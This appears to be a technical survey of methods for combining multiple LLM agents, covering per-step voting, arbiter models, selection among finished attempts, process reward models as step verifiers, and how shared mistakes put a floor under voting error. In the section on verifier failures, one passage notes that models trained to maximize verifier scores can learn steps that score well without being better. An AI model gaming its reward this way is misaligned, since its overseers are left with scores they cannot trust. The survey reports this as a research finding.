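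Lee and colleagues suggest that votes split between actions with similar meanings but different wording. However, the grouping step should already have merged many of these, and Lee and colleagues don't report how many it missed. The same decline would occur if votes split between different good actions, as in the calculation above, or if the model tended to choose a wrong action at important steps.

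On a third benchmark, GoBrowse, a single agent scored 83.3%. When votes were counted without grouping, eight proposals also scored 83.3%, 16 scored 81.8% and 32 scored 80.1%. Grouping raised the score to 84.5% with eight proposals and 82.1% with 16. The gain with eight is only about four tasks out of 341, and even with grouping, 16 proposals did slightly worse than a single agent. In other GoBrowse runs, averaged over three repeats, voting on ten proposals scored slightly higher than a single agent, 88.0% against 86.9%.

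### Asking a model to choose

A system can also give the proposals to an *arbiter*, another model call that picks one of them. The arbiter in this study used the same gpt-oss-120b model. It received the user's goal, the earlier actions, the current page and one example from each group of proposals. Its instructions were to prefer actions that make progress, fit the page and don't repeat earlier failures.

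An arbiter can choose a good action that received only one vote. In the earlier example, at least one of five proposals is good 99% of the time, but the most frequent proposal is good only 49% of the time. With five proposals per step on Online-Mind2Web, replacing the vote with one arbiter call raised the success rate from 20.2% to 27.4%. On WebArena-Lite, it made almost no difference (42.8% against 42.4%).

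The arbiter can also reject a good action that nearly every agent proposed. One WebArena-Lite task was to find meat substitutes in an online grocery shop. Nine of ten proposals were to scroll down, which was correct because the category was further down the page. The arbiter instead clicked on "Pantry Staples", which opened the wrong category, and the task failed. The arbiter's instructions gave five criteria for a good action but did not include the number of votes, so a plausible argument for a minority action could outweigh nine votes for another.

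In 495 runs with an arbiter, Lee and colleagues counted how often it overruled a vote in which the leading action was more than 70 percentage points ahead of the next. The success rate was 46.9% in runs where this never happened, 36.6% where it happened once, and 29.6% where it happened at least twice. This doesn't prove that the arbiter caused the failures, because longer runs give it more chances to overrule a vote and may also be on harder tasks.

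The results are similar when tasks are grouped by how much the agents disagreed. On tasks where the agents mostly agreed, the success rate was 4.4 points lower with the arbiter than with a plain vote. On tasks where they disagreed more, it was four to six points higher with the arbiter.

### Using the arbiter only on divided votes

The method that Lee and colleagues propose, CATTS, follows the vote when agents mostly agree and calls the arbiter when they don't. One version uses the margin

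Δ = (share of votes for the leading action) − (share for the runner-up),

and calls the arbiter if 1 − Δ is above a threshold. With five proposals and a threshold of 0.5, the system follows the vote if at least four agents agree. A four-to-one vote has a margin of 0.6, so 1 − Δ is 0.4. A three-to-two vote has a margin of only 0.2, so it goes to the arbiter. In the grocery example, the nine-to-one vote has a margin of 0.8, and the system would have scrolled down.

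Another version uses the *entropy* of the votes, −Σ pₐ log pₐ, where pₐ is the share of votes for action a. Entropy is zero when all agents agree and grows as their votes spread out. In a WebArena-Lite test with ten proposals, agents were unanimous on about 40% of the steps, so an arbiter had nothing to decide there.

The next table compares the methods when each step has five proposals. The last row uses the measure and threshold that worked best on each benchmark. The best measure was the margin on WebArena-Lite and entropy on Online-Mind2Web.

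| Method | WebArena-Lite | Tokens | Online-Mind2Web | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| Vote on each step | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| Arbiter on each step | 42.8% | 442,000 | 27.4% | 960,000 |
| Ten arbiters vote on each step | 44.6% | 899,000 | 30.7% | 2.1 million |
| Arbiter on divided votes only | **47.9%** | 405,000 | **32.0%** | 922,000 |

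The figures in the last row are probably somewhat too high, because Lee and colleagues chose the best threshold using the same tasks they report results on. On WebArena-Lite, the seven margin thresholds they tried gave success rates between 44.2% and 47.9%, averaging 45.6%. Even the lowest of these rates is above the vote's 42.4%.

The paper's headline gain of 11.8 points on Online-Mind2Web compares its method, which scored 32.0%, with voting, which scored 20.2%. The method's gain over a single agent is smaller, at 9.4 points, because a single agent did better than the vote. The method also uses about five and a half times as many tokens as a single agent.

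On WebArena-Lite, CATTS used 12% fewer tokens than plain voting, even though it also makes arbiter calls. The most likely reason is that better choices led to shorter runs. With another model, Qwen3.5-122B, the extra calls used more tokens than they saved. CATTS used 544,000 tokens against 525,000 for the vote, but it succeeded on 40.6% of tasks, while voting over five proposals succeeded on 34.5%, the same as a single agent. With Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the difference in success rate was small, at 44.0% for CATTS and 42.2% for the vote.

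### Choosing among finished attempts

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, argue against choosing actions step by step. Even if the system picks the best action at every step, it commits early to one plan. When a task has several solutions, that plan may be harder than one the system never tries.

One system runs several agents on the same task, each on its own copy of the computer, and lets all of them finish. A language model then compares the screenshots before and after each action and writes a short account of what changed. A method called Behavior Judge gives all the accounts to another model call, which picks one attempt. No two agents need to take the same action.

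The paper compares the method with GTA1, in which a judge chooses among several proposed actions at each step. Both systems worked on 361 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, with at most 100 steps per task.

| System | Model | What the judge chooses | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1 | o3 | each action | 53.1% |
| Agent S3 | o3 | nothing, one attempt | 61.1% |
| GTA1 | GPT-5 | each action | 63.4% |
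| Agent S3 | GPT-5 | nothing, one attempt | 62.6% |
| Agent S3 with Behavior Judge | GPT-5 | one of ten attempts | **69.9%** |

With GPT-5, choosing among whole attempts scored 6.5 points higher than choosing each action, but the two systems use different agents, so this isn't a controlled comparison. With o3, a single attempt by Agent S3 beat GTA1 by eight points without any judge, so agent design can matter more than selection method. GTA1 also uses a judge at each step rather than a vote. The gain from 62.6% to 69.9% is better evidence because it comes from adding attempts and a judge to the same agent.

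Comparing the attempts with each other also mattered. In a test with GPT-5 Mini, a judge that scored each of ten attempts separately and picked the highest-scoring one reached 50.4%, barely above the 49.8% for a single attempt. Behavior Judge, which compared the attempts, reached 60.2%.

On 159 tasks, some of the ten GPT-5 attempts succeeded and others failed, so the choice mattered. Behavior Judge chose a successful attempt on 78.4% of these tasks according to the benchmark's own checks, and on 92.8% after people reviewed the apparent mistakes. Most of the remaining errors came from inaccurate accounts of what the agents did. In one case, the model writing the account missed a minus sign and reported that an agent had changed a photo's vibrancy to 17 instead of −17. In another, the judge preferred an agent that had clicked a lot over one that had finished the job with a short program.

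An attempt costs $0.72 on average, so ten attempts cost about $7.20 per task before any judging. If several agents share a small number of steps, each may run out before it finishes, and a single agent does better.

The attempts must also start from the same state and not interfere with each other. Running each attempt on its own copy of the computer makes this possible for local files, but not for a shared email account or shopping cart. If ten agents each complete a purchase, they will buy ten products. Step voting avoids this problem because the system carries out only the winning action.

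Judges do less well in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026), a broader test covering search, coding, reasoning and tool use. When agents made four attempts instead of one, the share of tasks solved by at least one attempt rose by roughly half. But agents often failed to identify the successful attempt, whether they judged each attempt alone, compared attempts in pairs or took a majority vote. Results sometimes got worse as the number of attempts grew. GPT-5 generally judged other models' attempts less accurately than those models did themselves.

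### Voting over repeated runs

When a task ends in a short answer, a system can apply self-consistency to repeated runs of an agent. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested this on 200 questions that require combining facts from several articles. Each agent could search for an article, read it or give an answer. Four models each answered every question ten times, for 8,000 runs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last two columns give the results when the system answers only if three runs agree.

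| Model | One run | Majority of 3 | Majority of 10 | Correct when all 3 agree | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6 | 75.6 | 78.0 | 87.2 | 53.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5 | 82.2 | 83.5 | 87.8 | 61.8 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 80.5 | 88.1 | 55.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 72.3 | 71.7 | 73.4 | 64.7 |

Majority voting over three runs gained 0.1 to 2.0 points. Mehta contrasts this with gains of 5 to 17 points when models vote on reasoning problems without using tools. The proposed explanation is that an early wrong action commits a run to the wrong path. For example, an agent that searches for the wrong person then reads the wrong articles and bases its answer on them. If this happens in most runs, the majority answer is wrong too.

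The data only partly fit this explanation. Llama's runs took different actions by the second step on about half of the questions, and its accuracy on these was 71.7%, compared with 85.8% on the others. But agreement at the second step was little better than chance at predicting whether the majority answer would be right. Harder questions could also cause both early disagreement and wrong answers, and Mehta notes that the study cannot establish causation.

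The small gains don't show that step voting would have done better. If most runs begin with the same wrong search, that search also wins a vote on the first step. Step voting could help if only a few runs make a mistake at each step but most make one at some point, as in the earlier calculations. Mehta did not test this.

For three of the models, agreement between runs was more useful for deciding when to answer. When all three runs agreed, these models were right 87% to 88% of the time. But answering only when the runs agree leaves many questions unanswered. Llama answered just over half of the questions, so it got only 47% of all questions right, compared with 73.6% for a single run. This approach is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is much worse than no answer, or if a person can handle the remaining questions.

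### Exploring code and writing patches

Agreement may be useful at some steps and not at others. *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (Chen, Nian and colleagues, August 2026) applies this idea to agents that fix bugs in real software. Its system, RISA, samples 16 proposals at each step and treats exploratory steps, such as reading files and running tests, differently from steps that write a patch to the code.

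RISA compares proposals using the model's internal activity. The models in this study are *mixtures of experts*, which send each token through a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. RISA treats two proposals as similar if the model uses the same experts to a similar degree for both, even if their wording differs.

On exploratory steps, RISA picks the proposal least similar to the agent's recent actions. Among the fifth of attempts with the most varied actions, 33.8% fixed the bug, compared with 5.4% among the fifth with the most repetitive actions. A popular proposal may be just another variation on something the agent has already tried.

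When at least two proposals write a patch, RISA favours one that resembles the others. This is close to a vote, but counts similar proposals instead of identical ones. Agreement can still mislead, because all the proposals at a step start from the same history. Chen and colleagues found that proposals leading to a working fix resembled their neighbours about as much as those that didn't. Agreement between separate attempts was more informative, because the agents might have read different files and run different tests.

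RISA therefore also makes four complete attempts and submits the patch that is most similar to the other three. On a benchmark of 500 bugs, with two models at three levels of reasoning effort, this fixed 48.2% of the bugs on average. Choosing randomly among the same attempts fixed 44.9%, and choosing the patch whose changed lines overlapped most with the others fixed 48.0%. Using the model's internals was thus only 0.3 percentage points better than simply comparing the text. Always choosing the best attempt would have fixed 60.9%, so both methods achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement over random choice.

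These figures measure only the final choice, because every method chose from attempts that RISA had already guided. In a smaller test on 200 bugs, the full system fixed 50.5%, compared with 45.4% for a random choice among unguided attempts. The main comparison has no version that takes a plain vote on each step, so it doesn't show how much the separate treatment of exploratory steps contributes.

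### Sharing facts while taking different routes

Agents that take different routes can't easily vote on the next action, but they may still disagree about a fact. For example, one agent may date a company's founding to 1987 and another to 1978. *ExComm* (May 2026) describes a system that uses such conflicts to catch mistakes during a run.

Each agent keeps a list of claims about the problem and a plan for solving it. After each step, a separate module compares the lists to find claims that contradict each other. It checks these with tools such as web search or a program, and sends the result only to the agents involved. They add the correction to their lists but keep the original claim in case the check was wrong. Another module compares the plans and redirects agents whose approaches have become too similar.

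This design depends on agents making different mistakes. In runs with four agents, between 67% and 71.5% of errors contradicted another agent's belief. For 6% to 14% of errors, another agent held the same false belief, and for the rest, no other agent had a relevant belief. Language models classified the errors, so these percentages are approximate.

The researchers tested the system on competition mathematics and on GAIA, a set of questions that require tools such as web search. With Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, the system averaged 46.2%, compared with 34.1% for a single agent and 39.8% for four agents that did not communicate. The best alternative, which explored and pruned a tree of partial solutions, averaged 40.5%. With a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, the system averaged 62.3% and the best alternative 57.3%.

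*ExComm* settles conflicts by looking for evidence rather than counting votes. If three agents give one date and the fourth gives another, the fourth agent's date can still be accepted. The agents can also keep following different routes, which step voting would not allow. However, the method adds a round of comparison, and sometimes of checking, after every step.

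## What do step verifiers add to counting votes?

A step verifier can select a correct chain that a majority vote would reject, because it scores the content of each step instead of counting how many agents agree. Accuracy gains over a plain majority vote have ranged from less than one percentage point to more than ten, and they tend to be small where the vote is already accurate. The main risk is that a verifier scores the same kind of step wrongly every time, and running it again does not correct this.

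### Judging a step instead of counting it

If two of the three agents in the pen problem write 4 × 12 = 46 and make no other mistake, both kinds of voting return 80 dollars, although the third agent has the right answer. A verifier that can multiply would reject 46 and accept 48. It could also accept 48, 24 and 3.5 as first steps on three different routes, whereas a vote would split three ways.

Counting votes only requires checking whether two answers match, while verifying a step requires enough knowledge of the subject to distinguish a right step from a wrong one. Many verifiers are *process reward models*, language models trained to score each step, usually with the probability that the step is correct. An *outcome reward model* gives a single score to the whole solution.

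### From step scores to an answer

To compare chains, a program has to combine each chain's step scores into one number. The table shows three ways to do this for three invented chains.

| Step scores | Product | Minimum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps at 0.95 | 0.60 | **0.95** | **0.95** |
| Two steps at 0.99, one at 0.65 | **0.64** | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Nine steps at 0.99, one at 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.91 |

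If each score is the probability that a step is right given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole chain is right. The product penalizes long chains, so the three-step chain scores higher than the ten-step one despite its doubtful step. The minimum is the weakest step's score, regardless of the chain's length. The average, which *Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling* (2025) uses, can hide a fatal mistake. It ranks the third chain above the second, although the third contains a step that is probably wrong.

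A system can then use the scores in three ways. It can return the answer of the highest-scoring chain (*best-of-N* selection). It can keep the final-answer vote but weight each chain's vote by its score. Or it can score steps while the agents are still working and use the scores to decide how to continue. The arbiter for website tasks made this kind of decision without numerical scores.

The weighted vote returns

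argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a) · fᵢ,

where fᵢ is the verifier's score for chain i. With many chains, an answer's total is proportional to its share of the votes multiplied by the average score of the chains that reach it. If 30% of chains give the right answer and 40% give the same wrong one, the weighted vote succeeds only if the correct chains score more than a third higher on average. Average scores of 0.8 and 0.5 are enough, since 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20.

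### Early comparisons with majority voting

Li, Lin and colleagues (2022) introduced this weighted vote in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*. They sampled 100 chains for each question from an OpenAI model, using five prompts. Using chains for 1,000 questions with known answers, they trained a much smaller model to predict whether a chain leads to the right answer. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems solved from the same chains.

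| Model | Plain vote | Highest-scoring chain | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 21.3 | 27.0 | **30.6** |
| text-davinci-002 | 61.3 | 62.7 | **68.9** |
| code-davinci-002 | 80.0 | 65.9 | **82.3** |

With code-davinci-002, choosing the chain the verifier scored highest was 14 points worse than counting votes, but weighting the votes by the verifier's scores was better than counting them equally. In a weighted vote, many other chains can together outweigh a single overrated one, which could decide a best-of-N selection on its own.

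The verifier in this table judged whole chains. Li and colleagues also trained a version that judges single steps, and it changed the three weighted results by only +0.3, +1.3 and −0.8 points. They had no human labels for the steps, so they marked a step in a failed chain as wrong, along with everything after it, if no successful chain contained an equivalent step. This can mislabel a correct step in an unusual solution, so the small changes may partly reflect poor labels.

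In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to produce about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. The labellers stopped at the first mistake in each solution. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4 on these labels and used the product of its step scores to choose among up to 1,860 solutions per problem. This method solved 78.2% of 500 competition problems, and its lead over majority voting grew with the number of solutions per problem.

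Lightman and colleagues also tested the verifier on recent exam questions that the model could not have seen in training, with 100 solutions per question.

| Test | Questions | Majority vote | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | **86.7%** |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | **80.0%** |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | **86.7%** |
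| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | **53.2%** |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | **72.9%** |

The process reward model got about 27 more questions right than the vote, and about 17 of these came from the AMC, the one test where the vote was usually wrong. It also often found correct solutions to competition problems that the language model solved only a few percent of the time. A vote can pick the correct answer to such a problem only if the wrong answers are very scattered.

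In this study, unlike the earlier one, weighting the vote by the verifier's scores was not noticeably better than picking the highest-scoring chain. One likely reason is that this verifier was accurate enough without a vote to guard against its mistakes. The comparison gives each method the same number of solutions, but using the verifier takes more computation because it has to read every solution once. Training it also took a lot of human work.

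### Voting on whether a step is valid

*Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) combines votes with verification in a method called Unanimity-Plurality Voting. A model samples several complete chains of reasoning, then judges the validity of each step several times and takes the majority judgment. The method discards every chain with a step judged invalid and takes a plurality vote on the final answers of the rest.

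Here agents vote yes or no on one step at a time, so two good steps never compete for votes as they can in MAKER, where agents choose among possible next steps.

Judging each step several times matters because one false alarm is enough to discard a correct chain. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of valid steps, a correct ten-step chain survives only 60% of the time. Deciding each step by a majority of three independent judgments raises that to 93%.

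Now suppose the judge also accepts wrong steps 30% of the time. With three judgments per step, a ten-step chain with one wrong step passes 20% of the time. In the earlier example, 12 of 40 chains gave the right answer and 16 gave the same wrong one, so the wrong answer won. About 11 of those 12 correct chains and three of the 16 wrong ones would pass this filter, so the right answer would win. But if the 16 wrong chains all contain the same plausible mistake, and the judge accepts it as readily as a valid step, about 15 of them pass and the wrong answer still wins.

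### A judge trained to explain its verdict

Human labels are expensive, so later verifiers often learn from automatic ones. *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) estimates the value of a step from what follows it. It first teaches a model to divide its reasoning into chunks that each serve a single purpose, because splitting at line breaks often separates an equation from its explanation. The model then writes 16 completions from the end of each chunk, and the share that reach the right answer is the estimated success rate from that point.

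Under the simplest labelling rule, a chunk is good if any completion succeeds. A chunk that lowers the success rate from 60% to 55% therefore gets the same label as one that raises it from 10% to 50%. Two other rules address this by using the change in the rate from one chunk to the next. All three measure whether a chunk helps this particular model, which is not quite the same as whether it is correct. A valid step that leads to a difficult calculation can look bad, and a slip the model usually corrects later can look harmless.

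The judge is another copy of the same model. It writes an analysis of the chunk before giving its verdict, and it is trained with reinforcement learning to give verdicts that match the labels. Labelling the data for the 7-billion-parameter model took about 14 days on eight A100 processors.

Xiong and colleagues tested the judge on ProcessBench, a set of about 3,500 solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step, if any. The score is the harmonic mean of the judge's accuracy on solutions with right final answers and its accuracy on those with wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores zero. The best judge scored 61.9, compared with 39.7 for a classifier that was trained on the same labels but gave no explanations. The best judge's scores ranged from 72.4 on GSM8K problems to 52.4 on the hardest set, where it still made many mistakes.

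Taking the majority of eight judgments raised the scores of three versions of the judge by only 1.3 to 2.2 points. Xiong and colleagues suggest that voting adds little because a verdict has only two possible values. Wrong answers to an arithmetic problem can split the vote among many values, but wrong verdicts on a step are all the same.

The judge was also used during problem solving. The model wrote one chunk at a time, and whenever the judge rejected a chunk, the model tried again from the same point, up to five times. On 500 competition problems, this raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 73.3% to 79.0%, and that of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 44.7% to 51.9%. The smaller model discarded about 885 tokens per problem and kept 596, not counting the judge's own analyses. The baseline was a single unguided chain, so these results don't show whether voting over several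 chains would have gained as much from the same number of tokens.

### Guiding several agents with a rough score

Agents can also use step scores to choose which peers to consult. In *Adaptive Coopetition* (Huang, Miin and colleagues, 2025), three agents work on a mathematics problem step by step, and a 7-billion-parameter process reward model scores each agent's reasoning so far. In each round, an agent either collaborates by merging its work with the highest-scoring peer's reasoning, or competes by asking high-scoring peers to criticize its work. The system then takes a majority vote on the final answers.

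To choose between the two actions, an agent picks the action a with the largest value of

Q(a) + C√(ln N/N(a)),

where Q(a) is the average change in score after that action so far, N is the total number of actions taken, N(a) is the number of times the agent has chosen a, and C is a constant. The second term makes the agent occasionally retry an action it has used less often.

With DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o as the agents, the system solved 54% of problems from a difficult set, compared with 37% to 44% for ordinary debate and for single models that corrected themselves. In a test with 2,000 problems, agents that collaborated changed a wrong answer to a right one 1,016 times and a right answer to a wrong one 102 times. In the debate model of Choi and colleagues, such changes cancel out on average because agents only count each other's answers, whereas the verifier's score gives agents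 in this system information that is not in the count.

The formula contributed little. It reached 55.7%, while a simple rule that made agents collaborate whenever their score was above 0.5 reached 54.1% in the same test. The published baselines do not include a plain vote on the three models' first answers, so the gain over final-answer voting is unknown. Huang and colleagues leave tests with a less accurate or deliberately corrupted verifier for later work.

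### Judging only where chains diverge

AgentAuditor, the system in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, compares finished chains only where they differ. A program splits each chain into steps, converts each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and adds the chains to a tree one at a time. If a step is similar enough to one already at that point in the tree, the program merges the two. Otherwise, it starts a new branch.

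At each fork, a language model called the auditor receives the shared steps, the next few steps on each branch and the number of agents supporting each branch. It chooses a branch by checking the facts, the logic, the conditions of the problem and any added assumptions, and is instructed to ignore popularity. The process continues until one answer remains.

When two agents write 4 × 12 = 46, the auditor would compare that line directly with 4 × 12 = 48 and could choose the minority branch. But it can only select an existing chain. In the earlier example where each agent made one mistake at a different step, the best the auditor could do was follow agent C through 48 and 42 to a final answer of 82, while voting on each fixed step returned 84.

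The auditor replaced the final vote in four multi-agent systems, usually with three agents. Across four benchmarks, it was on average about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than majority voting. Gains were larger on GSM8K (2.9 to 5.5 points) and AMC competition problems (3.9 to 5.7) than on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (1.0 to 2.1). A model that compared whole chains did no better on average than majority voting.

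The next table gives the percentage of correct answers separately for questions where the majority was right and questions where the majority was wrong but a minority was right.

| Method | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, minority right | AMC, majority right | AMC, minority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | **100** | 0 | **100** | 0 |
| Judge comparing whole chains | 89.6 | 6.7 | 83.3 | 72.7 |
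| Model solving the problem again | 76.9 | 34.7 | 75.0 | 3.6 |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3 | **65.4** | 91.7 | **81.8** |

The vote scores 100 and 0 because of how the researchers divided the questions. On GSM8K, the auditor recovered far more minority answers than the judge that read whole chains, but on AMC its lead was only nine points. Part of the auditor's lead may come from its training to choose between correct and incorrect branches on questions from the benchmarks' training sets. The AMC results for correct majorities are exact twelfths, which suggests a small number of questions.

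Overruling the majority can turn a right answer into a wrong one. At the GSM8K rates, the auditor loses 2.7% of the questions that the vote gets right and recovers 65% of those where only a minority is right. It therefore beats the vote only if there is at least one question of the second kind for every 24 of the first. When the agents are accurate, there are few questions of the second kind.

The results for different models, all small at 3 to 8 billion parameters, fit this pattern. On GSM8K, the auditor added 3.3 to 4.1 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 0.8 to 1.6 with Qwen-3B, and 0.4 to 0.7 with Qwen-7B, whose votes were already right at least 92% of the time. The average gain of 3.2 points is thus a poor guide to what stronger models would gain on the same questions. Stronger models might gain more on harder problems where they still disagree, but these experiments don't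 test that.

### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier's mistakes matter most when they are systematic. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that process reward models learn from imperfect labels, so they can be biased or fail on unfamiliar kinds of reasoning. Models trained to maximize their scores can learn to produce steps that score well without being better. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that existing process reward models typically fail to generalize to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and that they did worse than *critic models*, which are general language models asked to check each step.

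Choosing the best of many chains can make such failures more likely. If one chain in a hundred is wrong but gets the verifier's highest score, a single chain has a 1% chance of being one of these, while a sample of a hundred has a 63% chance of containing at least one. Lightman and colleagues found no decline in accuracy up to 1,860 solutions, so the risk depends on how accurate the verifier is.

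A verifier that works step by step can also discard a correct branch before its result is visible. If an auditor has a 90% chance of choosing correctly at each fork, independently of the others, a correct chain survives five forks 59% of the time. AgentAuditor can therefore keep several plausible branches and compare them again at the end, and turning this option off lowered accuracy. Keeping more branches helps with close decisions, but the same auditor usually makes the final choice too, so a consistent mistake can still lead to a wrong answer.

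Another response is to use several verifiers that look for different problems. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) checks whether each step is relevant, calculates correctly and agrees with earlier steps. It also measures *perplexity*, which is higher when the model assigns a step a lower probability. It combines the step scores for each check with a geometric mean, which penalizes a weak step less than taking the minimum would. It then averages the checks, giving perplexity double weight.

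Weighting votes by these scores beat a plain majority vote over the same chains in 78 of 81 comparisons across nine datasets. When the system picked a single chain, the full set of verifiers beat perplexity alone by only 1.4 points on average. On a puzzle about whether a coin ends up heads or tails, the full set did worse than perplexity alone, scoring 64.0% compared with 72.8%. The relevance check gave lower scores to steps stating that someone did not flip the coin, although the solution depends on that information.

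The relevance and consistency scores also correlated only weakly with human judgments. Both checks used Falcon-40B, the same model that wrote the chains, so using several verifiers did not make their errors independent. The arithmetic check used Falcon-40B only to extract each formula, and a program did the calculation. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) goes further by replacing learned scores with programmed checks, such as whether a step's output has the required type. These checks need no labelled steps, but they cover only the properties someone has programmed.

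## What happens when the agents make the same mistake?

If agents sometimes make the same mistake, adding more of them reduces errors only up to a point. When most of them favour the same wrong answer on a question or step, extra votes make that answer more likely to win. This limits voting on final answers as well as on steps, but long chains are especially vulnerable under step-level voting because one such step spoils the whole task. Measurements show that different models share many of their mistakes, and repeated samples from one model can share nearly all of them. Researchers have tested few of the proposed remedies on step-level voting.

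### Why repeated samples share mistakes

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on half of a set of yes-or-no questions and 65% of the time on the other half, which makes it right 80% of the time overall. If its samples were independent, a second sample would be wrong 20% of the time whatever the first one answered. But a wrong first answer suggests the question is one of the harder ones, and the second sample is then wrong 31% of the time. The samples don't influence each other, but *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that they are correlated because questions differ in difficulty.

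A vote can still work despite this kind of correlation. In the example, each sample is more likely right than wrong on every question, so a large enough vote answers them all correctly. A large vote fails only on questions where the model's most likely answer is wrong.

Different models can make the same mistake for other reasons. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* lists overlapping training data, similar biases from later training, and prompts that push every agent towards the same answer. Agents may also read the same faulty document.

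### The error that remains

*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) calculates how a shared failure affects nine agents that vote yes or no. In 90% of cases, each agent errs 20% of the time. In the other 10%, something such as a misleading source raises every agent's error rate to 80%. Within each kind of case, the agents err independently.

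Let H(x) be the probability that the majority is wrong when each agent errs with probability x. If q is the chance of a shared failure, e the ordinary error rate and r the rate during a failure, the majority's overall error is

(1 − q)·H(e) + q·H(r).

With nine agents, H(0.2) is 1.96% and H(0.8) is 98.04%, which gives an overall error of 11.57%. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of agents and for a milder failure that raises the error rate to 40%.

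| Agents | Majority error, failure raises agents' errors to 80% | Majority error, failure raises them to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.0% | 22.0% |
| 3 | 18.3% | 12.9% |
| 9 | 11.6% | 4.4% |
| 25 | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| 101 | 10.0% | 0.2% |

In the first case, the error stops falling at 10%, the frequency of the shared failure, while in the second it keeps falling slowly towards zero. Aksu proves that, in general, a shared cause creates such a floor only if it can make the majority more likely to be wrong than right.

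Real questions don't divide neatly into ordinary cases and failures. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use a model in which each agent's judgment combines a component that all agents share with one of its own. The *latent correlation* ρ is the share of the variation that comes from the common component. If each agent is right with probability p, above one half, the error of an unlimited majority vote is

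Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, a single agent errs 20% of the time and an unlimited number of agents still err 13.9% of the time. This model always has a floor, because some questions are misleading enough to push every agent below one half.

Counting the votes differently does not remove the error floor. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the same limit and shows that majority voting is the best rule that uses only the votes when the two answers are equally likely to be correct and the agents err equally often whichever one is correct.

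### One bad step in a million

In a chain, the shared failure can be a single step that most agents get wrong in the same way. Suppose each step has a one-in-a-million chance of being like this. A task of 1,048,575 steps, the length of MAKER's puzzle, then contains no bad step with probability

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,048,575 ≈ 0.35.

A high vote lead k cannot raise the chance of success above this limit, because it makes the wrong option nearly certain to win at a bad step. Suppose that 60% of votes at a bad step go to one wrong option, and that agents are right 99% of the time on all other steps. The chance of finishing without an error is 0.15 with k = 3 and 0.41 with k = 4, then falls slowly towards 0.35 as k increases. It is slightly higher at k = 4 because the right option sometimes wins a bad step by luck when the required lead is small.

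With a large k, a 95% chance of success requires fewer than about one bad step in 20 million. If bad steps occur once in 100,000 steps, the chance of success is about one in 36,000. MAKER's error-free run does not rule out a rate of one in a million, because a run at that rate would still have a fair chance of success.

The figure of 0.35 is an average over many tasks. If the task and the model determine which steps are bad, as they seem to in Checkers Jumping, the same model will face the same bad steps each time it runs the task.

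Many samples can also agree on a wrong step. LEAD, Pushkin and Abbé's method, normally accepts a step in the 323-move puzzle if 17 separate votes agree. With GPT-5.2, unanimous wrong votes were so common that this setting would have brought the success rate close to zero, so they had to raise the number of votes to 70.

### The same mistake in a final-answer vote

If every agent has to pass through the bad step, a final-answer vote fails too. Suppose 60% of agents make the same mistake at one step of the ten-step chain and are right 90% of the time at each of the others. About 15.5% of chains are entirely correct, while 23.2% contain only the shared mistake and end in the same wrong answer. Even if the remaining chains' answers scatter, a large vote picks the shared wrong answer, which gets three votes for every two for the right one, the same ratio as at the bad step.

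A vote on the final answer can still be right when agents share a mistake, if they take different routes. Suppose 50% of agents take one route to the answer, 30% take another and 20% a third. On the first route, 90% of agents make the same mistake at one step, and nobody makes any other mistake. If each agent finishes its own chain, 45% give the wrong answer and 55% the right one, so a large vote is right. If the agents vote on each step, they choose the first route because it is the most popular. All of them then face the step where 90% make the mistake, so a large vote on that step is wrong.

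When the only mistake is a shared one at a single step, a large final-answer vote does at least as well as a large step vote. The wrong answer can win a majority of final answers only if more than half of the agents take the flawed route, and then the step vote chooses that route too. Final-answer voting loses this advantage on long chains, where random mistakes leave too few chains correct. It also loses it when agents misunderstand the question, because every route then starts from the same misunderstanding.

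No study covered here directly compares the two schemes and measures how often agents make the same mistake. In the *ExComm* runs described earlier, only a small share of errors were false beliefs that another agent also held.

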